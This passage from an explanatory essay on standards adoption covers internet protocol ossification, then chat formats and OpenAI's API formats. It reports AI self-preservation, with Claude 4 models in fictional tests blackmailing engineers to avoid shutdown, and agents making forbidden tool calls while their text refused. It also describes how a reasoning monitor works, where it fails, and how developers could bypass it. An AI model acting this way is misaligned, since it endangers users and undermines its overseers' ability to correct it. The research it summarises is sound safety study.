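Many servers dropped the connection instead, as did some middleboxes (firewalls and other equipment that inspect traffic on its way). Their makers could easily miss the mistake because it caused no trouble until browsers had a higher version number to send. Thomson and Pauly (2021) write in RFC 9170, *Long-Term Viability of Protocol Extension Mechanisms*, that the problem was severe enough for the designers of TLS 1.3 to abandon this way of choosing a version.

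Software had often dealt with such failures by retrying with the new feature turned off. This is dangerous in a security protocol because an attacker can cause a failure on purpose and so turn off the new protection without either side noticing, as Benjamin (2020) explains in *Applying Generate Random Extensions And Sustain Extensibility (GREASE) to TLS Extensibility* (RFC 8701).

TLS 1.3, published in 2018, instead makes its connections look like TLS 1.2. The browser puts the number for TLS 1.2 in the old version field of its first message and lists the versions it actually supports in an extension, which older servers ignore. A TLS 1.3 server also puts the old number in its reply and gives the real version in an extension. The two sides can also send some meaningless data to make the exchange look like a resumed TLS 1.2 session. This works, but the old version field no longer shows which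 version is in use.

Engineers call this problem ossification. The specification allows a change, but the software and equipment already in use don't. It has affected other protocols too. IP packets begin with a version number, but IPv6 still needed its own label on Ethernet networks because some equipment couldn't be relied on to read that number correctly. IPv4 has about 268 million addresses reserved for future use, and nobody has found a workable way to release them. TCP Fast Open, a feature meant to speed up connections, failed because it had to work almost everywhere and a very small number of network paths blocked it.

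### Keeping extension points in use

An extension point is a place where a protocol's designers left room for additions, such as a list that can take new values. Benjamin compares an unused extension point to a joint that has rusted shut. His remedy, GREASE, is to keep extension points in regular use.

RFC 8701 reserves sixteen version numbers that will never refer to a real version, along with similar values for other lists. A browser that supports TLS 1.3 and 1.2 can add one of these numbers to the list it sends, such as "0x3A3A, TLS 1.3, TLS 1.2". A correct server ignores the first entry and chooses from the others. A faulty server fails immediately, while it is still new and its makers can fix it. The browser picks the number at random because a programmer who always saw the same fake value might write an exception for it and leave the fault in place.

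Thomson and Pauly describe the limits of GREASE. It tests whether software ignores unfamiliar values, but it can't show that a real new feature would work. It also wouldn't have kept the old TLS version field usable, because that field held a single highest number instead of a list. And someone has to accept some failed connections to find the faults.

Thomson and Pauly prefer real use, and email is a good example. Every message depends on header fields, and people invent new ones all the time, so mail servers have to ignore those they don't recognize. DKIM could therefore put its signature in a new header field without disrupting older servers. SPF's designers had a harder time with the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory of domain names. A new type of DNS record would have taken years to become reliable, so they put SPF's list in a general-purpose text record.

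People can sometimes repair an extension point that has become hard to use. For years, when a server mishandled a DNS extension mechanism, other DNS software stopped using the mechanism with that server. In 2019, DNS software makers and large operators agreed on a day to remove this workaround. Removing it took what Thomson and Pauly call an "enormous coordination effort", and a small number of servers became unreachable for most users.

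### What separates quick changes from slow ones

Four conditions seem to account for most of the difference: few adopters, a gatekeeper that can refuse old traffic, a private benefit for whoever adopts first, and extension points that people use. Four cases are too few to show how much each condition matters, and the ARPANET had nearly all of them at once. The cases do show that some conditions can make up for the lack of others.

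The spread of a new standard depends less on how many adopters it needs than on how many people have to decide to adopt it. CircleID's *IPv6 Growth Remains Concentrated Among Major Infrastructure Providers* reports that more than half of measured website hosts now offer IPv6, largely because a few big hosting and cloud companies turned it on. Similarly, thousands of developers have written software for language models, but most requests go to a few companies or through a few widely used libraries.

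A gatekeeper can get a very large number of adopters to change, as Google did with email. It doesn't have to own the standard, but it must be able to refuse to accept the old way. China's government has promoted IPv6 through targets in its five-year plan. 宫 (2026), in *我国IPv6活跃用户数达8.69亿*, reported for the state news agency Xinhua that 77 percent of the country's internet users had IPv6 in December 2025, but that it carried only 34.55 percent of traffic in June 2026. Most networks there still run IPv4 alongside IPv6, so the old version continues to work.

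AI companies can stop accepting old requests to their own APIs, as OpenAI did when it shut down its Assistants API on 26 August 2026 and directed developers to newer interfaces. But they can't make other companies that copied a format stop accepting it.

The condition that safety measures most often lack is a private benefit to whoever adopts them. TLS 1.3 had one because it sets up connections faster than TLS 1.2, so a website and a browser that both supported it benefited immediately. A company that authenticated its email mostly protected other people until Google made delivery depend on it. A safer way for models to ask permission before acting could have the same problem if the developer bears the burden of the extra step and the harm it prevents would have fallen on someone else. A large customer or a model provider might then have to require it, as Google did with email authentication.

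Extension points are the only one of the four that designers can put in place in advance, and they are easy to add while a format is new. The stop codes in Anthropic's API are one example. A program written to handle seven values may fail when it receives an eighth that means a human must approve the next step, or it may ignore it. If providers occasionally added harmless new values, developers would find such faults before a safety measure depended on a new value. A deprecation policy like MCP's can help developers prepare for removals in a similar way, provided its maintainers do remove features.

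## The chat window and the assistant that answers in turns

Unlike internet protocols, the chat window did not start with a written specification. OpenAI used it for a research demonstration in 2022, competitors copied it, and more than a billion people now use language models this way. Companies have also trained their models on conversations, so the format is built into the models as well as the interface.

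### From demonstration to dominant design

When ChatGPT launched, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "an early demo". On its third anniversary, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted a Forbes report that OpenAI nearly didn't release it. In autumn 2022, the company had decided to shelve the chatbot and concentrate on products for particular fields, but it reversed that decision in November after those products failed to catch on among its own staff. ChatGPT gained a million users in its first five days.

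This resembles the small events in Arthur's model, but chance probably explains the timing better than it explains the format. People already knew how to exchange messages, and OpenAI gave practical reasons for using dialogue, such as letting users ask follow-up questions. Microsoft, Google and Anthropic all released chat assistants within four months. Innovation researchers call this a dominant design, a form of product that competitors settle on and then mostly compete to improve.

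OpenAI also trained the model to fit the format. Human trainers wrote conversations, playing both the user and the assistant. OpenAI then took messages the model had written, generated several alternatives to each, and had trainers rank them. It used the rankings to build a second model that scored replies, then trained the chatbot further with those scores.

ChatGPT's trainers compared single replies, which may have shaped the model's habits as well as the format of its answers. OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT was often too wordy, partly because trainers preferred longer answers that looked more comprehensive. It also said that its models usually guessed what an ambiguous question meant instead of asking. A company can redesign its chat window without changing the model, but it would have to retrain the model to remove habits like these.

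### Chat still has far more users than agents

OpenAI (2025) reported more than 800 million weekly ChatGPT users at its developer conference in October 2025. It reported more than 1 billion active users by July 2026 (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*, 2026) and more than 1.2 billion weekly users by the end of September (Sina, *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景*, 2026). In December, DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, citing Bloomberg, reported that more than 100 million of them pay.

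Agents, which work through a task on their own and call tools as they go, have fewer users than chat assistants but are growing much faster. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had 1.6 million weekly users in early March 2026. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reported more than 5 million by June, about a fifth of them knowledge workers. In September, OpenAI reported more than 35 million for Codex and ChatGPT Work combined.

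That is about 3 percent of ChatGPT's weekly total. All these figures come from OpenAI. Counting users understates how much work agents do, since one agent can run for hours on a single request.

Agents change turn-taking more than they change the chat window. People usually still start an agent by typing a request and read a message when it finishes. But in a chat, the user sees each reply before anything else happens, while an agent may take hundreds of steps between two messages from the user.

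Some products don't use turns. Moshi, a voice model that the French laboratory Kyutai released in 2024, processes the user's speech and its own as two parallel streams, so it can listen while it talks. Other software doesn't need conversation. A program that sorts insurance claims may need only a category from a fixed list, and since August 2024, OpenAI's API has let developers require answers in a format they define. Models can work without the chat format, but consumers have mostly stayed with it so far.

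### How quickly users settle into habits

People may keep using a product in the same way because they stop trying alternatives. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) looked for this in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, using 139,535 conversations that 7,955 people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024. The conversations came from WildChat, a collection of chats that users agreed to share.

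Zhu and colleagues used only the first message of each conversation and separated the task from the wording around it. In "please help me write a poem", the task is writing a poem and the rest is wording. They converted each part into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, so they could measure how much each new message differed from the same person's earlier ones.

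People kept bringing new tasks but seldom tried new kinds of wording. According to the curves that Zhu and colleagues fitted to their long-term users, after 20 conversations a person has brought about 14 kinds of task but used only three or four kinds of wording, two of them typically within the first five conversations.

Words that people used in their first five conversations were also much more common in their later ones:

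| Word or mark | Later frequency if used early | Later frequency if not used early | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "please" | 29% | 2.5% | 11.5 |
| "can you" | 23% | 2.0% | 11.5 |
| "help" | 17% | 1.0% | 16.3 |
| "I" | 23% | 4.0% | 5.7 |
| comma | 23% | 9.5% | 2.4 |

The ratio ranged from 5.7 to 49.4 across the study's 13 words and phrases. The comma was included for comparison because people use it without much thought about whom they are addressing.

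People who write "please" early may keep writing it because they are polite, whatever happens in their first conversations. Zhu and colleagues tried to allow for this with a statistical model that gave each person their own baseline. The odds of later use were still 13 to 242 times higher for people who used a word early. But whether someone used a word early is a fixed fact about that person, so the model can't separate the effect of early use from whatever led to it. Zhu and colleagues accept that their data can't establish causes. The study is good evidence that habits form within about five conversations, but it doesn't show that a different start would have produced different habits.

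The same caution applies to their finding that people whose first few messages varied more in wording kept using the chatbot longer. Each 0.01 increase in the average distance between those messages, where identical texts have a distance of 0, was associated with about 5 or 6 percent more days of use. But people who expect to use a chatbot a lot may also experiment more at the start.

These habits can change when people try a new model. Zhu and colleagues studied 246 people who had used GPT-3.5 and then tried GPT-4. Their last few GPT-3.5 messages were worded very similarly, but their first GPT-4 messages differed from those about as much as a beginner's messages differ from each other. They chose to switch, perhaps because they had new kinds of work to do, which could also explain the change. Wording also varies with the subject of a conversation. When people asked for emotional support,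 their wording differed from their usual style nearly twice as much as it did in a random sample of their conversations.

This path dependence differs from the keyboard's because chatbot users did not converge on shared wording. Wording still varied more between people than between one person's successive messages. A person can take a private habit to any product that accepts ordinary text, without waiting for anyone else to switch. These habits may tie people to typing requests in their own words, but they do little to tie them to a particular company or to taking turns.

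### Whether beliefs can lock in too

Another study, *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025), used WildChat to examine whether chatbots could entrench what people believe. The concern is a feedback loop in which companies train models on what people write, people pick up ideas from the models, and companies train the next models on the result. If people and models each treat the other as an independent source, they count the same opinion repeatedly and become too confident in it.

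Their mathematical version has one AI model and N − 1 people, all trying to estimate the same quantity. Each person makes their own noisy measurements and also hears the model's estimate. The model gives weight λ₁ to each person's belief, and each person gives weight λ₂ to the model's. The group becomes locked in to a false estimate if

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1.

The left-hand side is the factor by which the weight of a belief grows each time it goes from the people to the model and back. With 100 people, the condition holds if both weights are slightly above 0.1, because 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. Below the threshold, the fresh measurements have more influence and everyone's beliefs approach the truth. The basic version keeps the weights constant and doesn't let people talk to each other, so it shows how lock-in could happen but not how likely it is.

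Qiu and colleagues then measured the variety of ideas about morality, politics and religion in WildChat users' messages. They looked at three dates when the site replaced one version of a GPT model with a newer one. On their main measure, the trend in variety turned downward at all three.

Qiu and colleagues' other results were mixed. Over the whole period, variety fell among messages to GPT-4 but rose among messages to GPT-3.5. When they followed the most active 1 percent of users individually, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after updates, but only two were statistically significant, and the main one was not. They call this early-stage evidence and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. People might have started using the site for other things. A loss of variety in messages also doesn't show that anyone's beliefs changed, let alone became false.

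The two studies measured different things, which may be why new models coincided with more varied wording in one and less varied ideas in the other. Zhu and colleagues studied how individuals phrased requests after choosing a different model, while Qiu and colleagues mainly studied which ideas came up across all users when the site updated a model. The feedback loop could also arise with products other than chat, if people trusted a product's answers and the company trained on what they wrote.

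### Companions and long conversations

The chat format presents the model as someone who remembers what the user just said and answers in a consistent voice. Some people become attached to that persona. Zhu and colleagues mention the reaction when OpenAI abruptly withdrew GPT-4o on releasing GPT-5 in 2025. Some users felt they had lost a companion, and an adapter wouldn't have helped them.

Chen (2026), in *Pole-Anchored Measurement of Relational Positioning*, used three small open models to study how a model can come to present itself as a user's only support. The study's scale for replies runs from 0 (encouraging the user to turn to other people) to 6 (in effect, "you only have me"). In the main experiment, a system prompt and several turns of conversation set up either a dependent relationship or one with clear boundaries. Chen then replaced the system prompt with a generic one and continued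 both conversations with identical neutral messages.

The two kinds of conversation stayed about 60 points apart on a 100-point index of behaviour. Chen inserted messages that shifted the relationship. Deleting them from the history restored it, but continuing the conversation did not. This makes sense because the history sent with each request includes the model's earlier replies.

Safety tests that score replies one at a time, or give a single mark for healthy behaviour, can miss this. In another of Chen's experiments, some replies got full marks for being supportive and secure but scored 4 for dependence because they promised unconditional availability. Tests might not need many turns to catch the problem, since the effect stopped growing after about six. Measuring it is harder, because human raters agreed well about extreme replies but hardly at all about those in the middle, and Chen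 found no clear link between the behaviours studied and users actually becoming dependent.

### Laws written for conversations

Two American states have passed laws that treat the companion chatbot as a distinct kind of product. New York's took effect on 5 November 2025. It requires companies to tell users they aren't communicating with a human at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours while it continues. California's SB 243 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers systems with a natural-language interface that give human-like responses and can sustain a relationship over multiple interactions. If a company knows a user is a minor, it must by default remind them every three hours that they should take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. Both laws require companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts.

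The European Union's AI Act is less tied to chat. Article 50 requires companies to design AI systems so that people interacting directly with them know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. This would cover a voice agent that telephones a restaurant as well as a chatbot. Under the Act, the duty applies from 2 August 2026.

None of these laws gives companies much reason to keep the chat window, since a company can avoid some of the duties they impose by offering a different kind of product. The problem may instead be that the American rules fit other formats badly. A reminder every three hours makes sense in a long conversation but does little for someone who exchanges a few messages with a companion every day for a year.

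### Whether good behaviour in chat carries over to agents

Companies also developed much of their safety training for chat. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Anthropic trained its Claude 4 models, nearly all the exercises meant to teach harmless behaviour were chats without tools. This had worked for models that people mostly used in chat, but it was not enough for agents. In fictional test scenarios, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down.

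Other researchers have measured the gap by giving models harmful requests with and without tools. *Tool Specifications Matter* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, refused 58 percent of harmful requests as a chatbot but only 3 percent as an agent. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on requests about finance, healthcare, education and law. Depending on the model, 10 to 52 percent of the harmful requests it refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call when tools were available. Pan and colleagues kept the request the same in both settings, but Gupta and colleagues named particular tools in their tool versions, and this change in wording may explain part of their result.

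Pan and colleagues traced most of the problem to the structured format in which developers describe tools to a model. They measured how well the model's internal activity separated harmful requests from harmless ones, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Llama scored 0.927 in chat and 0.740 with tool descriptions in the usual format. Rewriting the descriptions as plain text raised the score to 0.885. Keeping the format but replacing the words with nonsense raised it only to 0.776. This may be because training has taught models to associate the format with carrying out tasks.

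This suggests a fairly simple remedy. Pan and colleagues' safeguard first has the model judge each request with the tools described in plain text, and passes the request on in the usual format only if it seems safe. Across four models, the average refusal rate for harmful requests rose from 23.8 to 70.6 percent. Developers could add such a check without changing the format their software depends on.

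Other studies found that tools affect refusals. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that much of the change appears as soon as a tool is available, before anyone tells the model to use it. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026), which covers models that handle images, suggests that a harmful request becomes less prominent as tool results accumulate. Showing the model the original request and image again before its final answer partly fixed this.

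Larger commercial models have had the problem too. In *Mind the GAP* (February 2026), Cartagena and Teixeira tested six of them, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, mostly with requests designed to get around their safety training. When the system prompt encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 had made a forbidden tool call in 79 percent of the cases where its final message refused the request. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figure was 7 percent.

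The 79 percent depends on how Cartagena and Teixeira scored the models. They usually counted any call to a tool that held sensitive data as forbidden, and they scored the refusal after the calls had finished. A model could therefore have looked up a patient's record and then declined to reveal it, which is better than revealing it but still means the model opened a record it shouldn't have. Claude's advantage came mainly from using tools less often. With a neutral system prompt, each of the six models avoided forbidden calls in only 11 to 24 percent of the cases where it called any tool. Companies have since released newer models.

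There is also good evidence that safety training in chat can carry over to agent tasks. Kutasov and colleagues started with a version of Claude that behaved badly in 22 percent of their agent scenarios. Training it on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in similar scenarios reduced the rate only to 15 percent. They then tried 3 million tokens of ordinary chats in which the user, not the model, faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave carefully reasoned advice, which reduced the rate to about 1 percent. They needed about 85 million tokens to get the same result from examples that resembled the tests, even after rewriting those examples to include the model's ethical reasoning.

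Adding tool descriptions to the old chat exercises also helped, even though the model didn't need the tools. Chat training can therefore still work when a model becomes an agent. Its success seems to depend on including the reasons for good behaviour and varying the format. Kutasov and colleagues were testing their own company's models, mostly in fictional scenarios. In later work, Anthropic still found concerning behaviour when it simulated a wider range of deployments in which an agent's mistakes could plausibly do harm.

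## The request format that competitors copied

In March 2023, OpenAI introduced its Chat Completions API, which takes requests as a list of messages with roles. Coffey and Mital (2025) write in *Why we built the Responses API* that OpenAI has always designed its APIs around how its models work, and by 2023 it was training them on conversations. Other companies soon accepted requests in the same format. OpenAI has since built a successor, but Chat Completions is still the closest thing the industry has to a common way of calling a model.

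### Why copying paid

Willison described Chat Completions in March 2025 as an "ad-hoc standard" that others in the industry had widely cloned. Google accepts the format for its Gemini models. OpenRouter, which gives developers access to models from many companies, also accepts it, as does OGX, software that companies run on their own computers.

Developers can try a company's models with little extra work if the company copies the format. In the forum thread under OpenAI's *Introducing the Responses API*, one developer gave this as the main reason for staying with Chat Completions. To reach another company's models, they only had to change the base URL, the address where a program sends its requests. Another developer in the thread, who might use GPT-4.1 one day and Meta's Llama 4 the next, was reluctant to adopt a new format "unless Responses becomes an industry standard".

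The network effect entrenches the format rather than OpenAI. Several companies use it to compete for the same developers, which weakens each company's hold on its customers, including OpenAI's. This competition also makes the format harder to retire, since a provider that stopped accepting it would lose an easy way to win customers from the others.

A copy reproduces the form of requests and replies, but not the services behind them, such as OpenAI's stored conversations. Copies can also add features. In *Gpt-5.6 chat completion reasoning effort*, another thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer noted that Google had found a way to return a summary of the model's reasoning through its version. No vendor-neutral specification defined what a complete copy should contain. Google and Anthropic also kept their own formats, which differ even in where the user's text goes. Anthropic's format puts it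 in a field called "messages", and Google's uses "contents" and "parts".

### One request in two formats

OpenAI introduced the Responses API in March 2025. OpenAI's *Migrate to the Responses API* shows which parts of the two formats correspond. For the weather assistant, with invented wording, they compare like this:

| Part | Chat Completions | Responses |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | First entry in `messages`, with the role "system": "Answer weather questions." | `instructions`: "Answer weather questions." |
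| Question | Next entry in `messages`, with the role "user": "How warm is it in Paris?" | `input`: "How warm is it in Paris?" |
| The model's tool call | Part of the assistant's message | A separate item of type `function_call` |
| The tool's result | Another message | An item of type `function_call_output`, with the ID of the call |
| Final answer | The content of a message inside `choices` | An item of type `message` inside `output` |

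The basic unit in Responses is a typed item, such as a message or a piece of reasoning. This suits agents, which may produce a long series of reasoning steps and tool calls before replying to the user. Chat Completions has to fit all of that into messages, which OpenAI describes as having "many concerns" glued together.

Responses also carries reasoning from one request to the next. Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer. A program using Chat Completions sends back the messages and tool results but not those steps, so the model has to work out its plan again. That hardly matters when looking up the temperature in Paris, but could matter a lot in a task with fifty tool calls. With Responses, OpenAI can store the reasoning or return it in encrypted form for the program to send back next time. The developer can't read it either way. In OpenAI's sample reply, the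 reasoning item's content and summary are both empty.

Responses lets OpenAI run some of the tools too. If a developer enables web search, the model can search several times and answer within a single request, as InfoQ explains. With Chat Completions, the developer has to supply the search function and run it.

Finally, the program can send the ID of the previous response instead of resending the whole conversation. OpenAI retrieves the earlier messages but still bills for their tokens. It stores responses by default, and now does the same with Chat Completions for new accounts. Developers can turn storage off in both.

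OpenAI says that GPT-5 scored 3 percent better on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software problems, when it used Responses with the same prompt. It also reports that cache use improved by 40 to 80 percent. If that is a relative increase, an application that had half its input cached would have 70 to 90 percent cached after switching. These are OpenAI's internal tests of a product it wants developers to adopt. Even if the results are accurate, they suggest that cost is a better reason to switch than quality.

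Switching is easy for simple programs. A plain list of text messages works in both formats, but programs that use tools or display answers word by word need changes, so Fast Company Middle East was only partly right to call Responses backwards compatible with software built on Chat Completions. Coding agents can make many of these changes, whereas David's typists each had to retrain themselves. Microsoft's *Upgrade your Azure OpenAI app from Chat Completions to the Responses API* offers instructions that an agent can use to migrate an application, and OpenAI has something similar for Codex. But agents don't help a developer who wants to keep using several providers and therefore needs all of them to accept the new format.

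### One API closed and another left behind

OpenAI has kept one widely used API and retired another, the Assistants API, which it launched as a beta in November 2023. Developers stored an "assistant", with its instructions and tools, on OpenAI's servers, along with "threads" of messages. Few other companies copied the API, perhaps because a copy would have needed that storage as well as a model.

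In March 2025, OpenAI said it would announce the end of the Assistants API in the first half of 2026 and then support it for 12 months, which would have kept it running into 2027. Instead, it made the announcement on 26 August 2025 and shut the API down exactly a year later, at least four months earlier than the original plan implied. Microsoft, which had offered the same API to its own cloud customers, told them to move by the same date.

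The shutdown also affected people who had never written code for it. A customer of the business software company Zoho posted OpenAI's email on a Zoho help forum, under the title *Deprecation Notice*, and asked what it meant for people who used Zoho's integration.

OpenAI's original plan promised a migration "with full data preservation". Developers could copy their threads before the shutdown, but OpenAI's *Assistants migration guide* now tells them to rely on messages their own application has stored. The guide also recommends turning each assistant into a "prompt", which is also stored on OpenAI's servers. In June 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove prompts too, on 30 November, so developers who took the advice had to move again. On 10 September, two weeks after the Assistants API closed, OpenAI opened a public beta of an Agents API that again keeps sessions on its servers.

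Chat Completions has fared better. When OpenAI introduced Responses, it called the older API an industry standard and wrote, "we intend to continue supporting this API indefinitely." Its commitment was weaker by November 2026, when it said only that Chat Completions "remains supported" and recommended moving everything to Responses over time. It gave no end date, and its list of planned endpoint removals from that month doesn't include Chat Completions. OpenAI's minimum notice periods, such as six months for generally available models, apply to models, not request formats.

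Competitors' copying probably helped protect Chat Completions. When OpenAI closed the Assistants API, developers who used it had no other provider that could run their code. If OpenAI closed Chat Completions, many developers could switch their programs to Google or OpenRouter the same day. But the Assistants API also never left beta, so this comparison can't show how much the copying mattered.

However, newer models do less through Chat Completions than older ones did. The restrictions began with GPT-5.4, which accepts tools in that format only when the developer turns reasoning off. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it removed tools from Chat Completions altogether for that model. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, the current models differ as follows:

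| Model | Tools in Chat Completions | Log probabilities and custom temperature, in either format |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No | No |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | No | Only with reasoning off |
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning off | Only with reasoning off |

The effective deadline for many developers is therefore the retirement of the older models. OpenAI will retire GPT-5 and o3, which predate the restrictions, on 11 December 2026, and GPT-5.1 on 1 April 2027. An application that needs both reasoning and tools will then have fewer OpenAI models to use through Chat Completions, even if OpenAI never closes it. OpenAI's original text-in, text-out API is a precedent. The company now labels it "legacy", and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists it as unsupported for that model.

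In the thread about GPT-5.6, one developer complained of "Responses lock-in" and thought developers were more likely to move to Google's version of Chat Completions than to adopt the new format. OpenAI may have restricted Chat Completions because models use tools better when they can still see their earlier reasoning. But the same developer pointed out that Responses allows tool calls even if the program discards the reasoning between requests. If that is right, the restriction is at least partly a product decision.

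OpenAI has also put pressure on other companies through Codex, its coding agent, which can work with their models. *The August 2026 Deprecation Wave* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that the command-line version of Codex stopped supporting Chat Completions in February 2026. Connecting another company's model then required a server that supported Responses. In *Deprecating chat/completions support in Codex*, a user reported that the latest version of LM Studio, a program for running models on a personal computer, didn't work with Codex in the new format. A company that makes a popular client can push a new standard by refusing to support the old one, much as Google did with email.

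### What users lose with log probabilities

A log probability is the logarithm of the probability a model assigned to a token. A model that answers "yes" to a yes-or-no question may have given that word a probability of 0.99 or only 0.55. The text is the same in both cases, but the log probabilities are about −0.01 and −0.60. Developers can use log probabilities to send uncertain answers to a person for checking, and outside researchers can use them to notice small changes in a model before they show up in its answers.

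If an API doesn't return the model's probabilities, people can estimate the probability of an answer by asking the same question repeatedly. It takes about 400 requests to measure a probability near 0.55 to within five percentage points. This would be expensive for researchers testing thousands of questions.

Losing log probabilities matters less for reasoning models than for older ones. After a long chain of reasoning, the probability of the final "yes" mostly reflects what the model has just written, and another run might end in "no". Repeating the question captures this variation, which a single set of log probabilities misses. Losing control of the temperature, a setting for how random the output is, is a separate problem, because testers often lower it to make results easier to reproduce.

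Switching formats doesn't restore these measurements. OpenAI withdrew them from Astra in both Responses and Chat Completions, so their absence is due to the model rather than the request format. But a format that includes a field for them can encourage providers to supply them.

### A neutral specification or an incumbent's format

On 15 January 2026, OpenAI and several partners published Open Responses, a specification that any provider can implement, based on OpenAI's Responses format. Willison (2026), in *Open Responses*, called this the standardization effort he had "most wanted" in the field. He had hoped for one based on Chat Completions because so many products already supported it, but accepted that Responses was designed for features of newer models, such as reasoning.

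The first partners in Open Responses included Hugging Face, OpenRouter and Vercel, along with the makers of LM Studio, Ollama and vLLM, three programs for running open models. Heise's *Open Responses* also lists the chipmaker Nvidia. The project's site now lists Amazon's cloud business, Databricks and Red Hat as backers as well, but not Anthropic or Google.

Most adoption so far has come from companies and programs that sit between developers and models. vLLM (2026) has added endpoints for the Responses format, and OGX reports that it passes all Open Responses tests. Databricks accepts Open Responses requests for Claude and Gemini and translates them into Anthropic's and Google's own formats (Jones, *What Open Responses changes for AI developers*). LiteLLM, a library for calling many companies' models, similarly accepts Responses requests for Anthropic's and Google's models.

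These are adapters, so developers can use the new format without Anthropic or Google adopting it. That makes adoption quicker but shallower. Jones, who works for the foundation that now hosts the project, gives no figures for how many requests use the shared format, but she invites developers to report "where information gets lost".

Open Responses gained a stronger claim to neutrality in October. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026), a Linux Foundation project that also hosts MCP, announced on 22 October that OpenAI had contributed the specification. Under Open Responses' *Technical Charter* (2026), a committee of maintainers decides technical matters by majority vote, with one vote each. An arm of the Linux Foundation holds the trademarks. Providers can add features under their own names, and software that doesn't recognize an addition is supposed to ignore it. If providers do this regularly,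 they could keep the format's extension points working, as new header fields did for email.

The other interpretation is that OpenAI is extending its own format to everyone else. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants its API format to become the industry standard* points out that if the effort succeeds, competitors will have to adapt to OpenAI's approach. The charter describes the specification as "built on the OpenAI Responses API". Existing maintainers also approve new ones, which gives the first maintainers a lasting advantage.

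The changes so far fit this second interpretation slightly better. OpenAI's changelog for Open Responses lists only two versions, from January and April 2026. The April version added WebSockets, which keep a connection open between requests, and compaction, which shortens a long conversation so that it still fits. OpenAI's own API offers both. The April version also made log probabilities optional, a little over four months before OpenAI released Astra without them. The reason may simply be that many providers can't or won't supply them. Both versions predate the new committee, though. It would be better evidence of neutrality if another company proposed a change and OpenAI then had to build it into its own API.

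A shared format can both save developers work and give OpenAI a head start, and most standards begin as somebody's product. The features that other providers copy along with the format matter more for safety.

### Monitoring that depends on the format

With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced a system that checks whether an agent is interpreting its instructions correctly in high-stakes situations, such as deleting files or transferring sensitive data. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* explains that the system reviews the model's reasoning and actions while the agent keeps working. If it finds a possible problem, it can block further requests in that conversation, but this doesn't undo any actions the agent has already completed. OpenAI warns that the system can miss real problems and flag legitimate work.

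Coverage depends on how the developer sends requests. The system monitors Responses requests, and it can stop a conversation automatically if the program keeps reasoning between requests or uses WebSockets or OpenAI's compaction. Otherwise, it can only send an alert. It doesn't cover Chat Completions, although other safety checks still apply. OpenAI's help pages are inconsistent about Responses requests that use none of the three mechanisms. *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* mentions monitoring only for Responses requests that use at least one.

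Part of this has a technical reason. To stop a conversation, OpenAI has to recognize that the next request continues it. A stored ID or an open connection makes that easy, but a Chat Completions request is a fresh transcript that the developer may have edited. This explains why stopping is difficult, but not why there are no alerts, because OpenAI's servers generate the model's reasoning in both formats. Other checks work in both formats. For example, developers have been able to request moderation scores, which rate content for potential harm, through either API since June 2026.

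The gap is smaller than it sounds. Astra accepts tools only through Responses, so any agent that uses standard tool calls sends its requests in a format OpenAI can monitor. A developer could avoid this by having the model write commands as ordinary text for other software to run, but few would have a reason to. Moving tools to Responses therefore lets OpenAI monitor most of Astra's agents, though that was probably not the original purpose, since OpenAI began restricting tools in Chat Completions several models earlier.

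The monitoring seems useful, particularly for developers who have none of their own. Its quality is harder to judge. It relies on reading the model's reasoning, and The Stack's *Chief Scientist warns over "unchecked alien intelligence"* reports that OpenAI found Astra's reasoning substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models.

Reduced privacy is one drawback, though privacy and monitoring conflict less than one might expect. OpenAI has agreed to retain none of some organizations' data. For these customers, it turns off storage automatically, decrypts any returned reasoning in memory and discards it after use. Monitoring can still trigger alerts about their requests, but an alert may not include a reason, in which case the customer has to work out what went wrong from its own records.

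A more serious problem is that outsiders can't check the reasoning. OpenAI can read the reasoning that its monitor checks, while the developer holds only an encrypted copy. Goedecke argues in *The whole point of OpenAI's Responses API is to help them hide reasoning traces* that OpenAI designed the API for this concealment. That seems too strong, because carrying reasoning forward helps agents, and Chat Completions never gave developers OpenAI's raw reasoning either. But encryption does let OpenAI offer that benefit without letting anyone else see the reasoning. If the monitor stops an agent, the developer can review the agent's actions but can't check whether the monitor interpreted the agent's reasoning correctly. Inside the company, OpenAI monitors everything Astra does, including its full reasoning.

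Dependence on one provider is another drawback. Other companies' models can't use the encrypted reasoning, and their servers can't use the ID of a stored response. Developers who avoid these features so they can leave OpenAI may also lose the automatic stop. WebSockets partly solve this, because Open Responses now includes them and other providers could support them too. However, the monitoring itself is not part of the shared format. Neither version's list of changes includes a standard way for a provider to report that it has stopped an agent for safety reasons, so a developer who uses three providers may have to handle three different signals, or find that two of the providers send none.

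## The system prompt and the ranking of instructions

OpenAI's old and new request formats both accept a system prompt written in ordinary language. A company can edit this text to change how its product behaves without retraining the model. The edit works only to the extent that the model has learned to give the system prompt more weight than what the user types.

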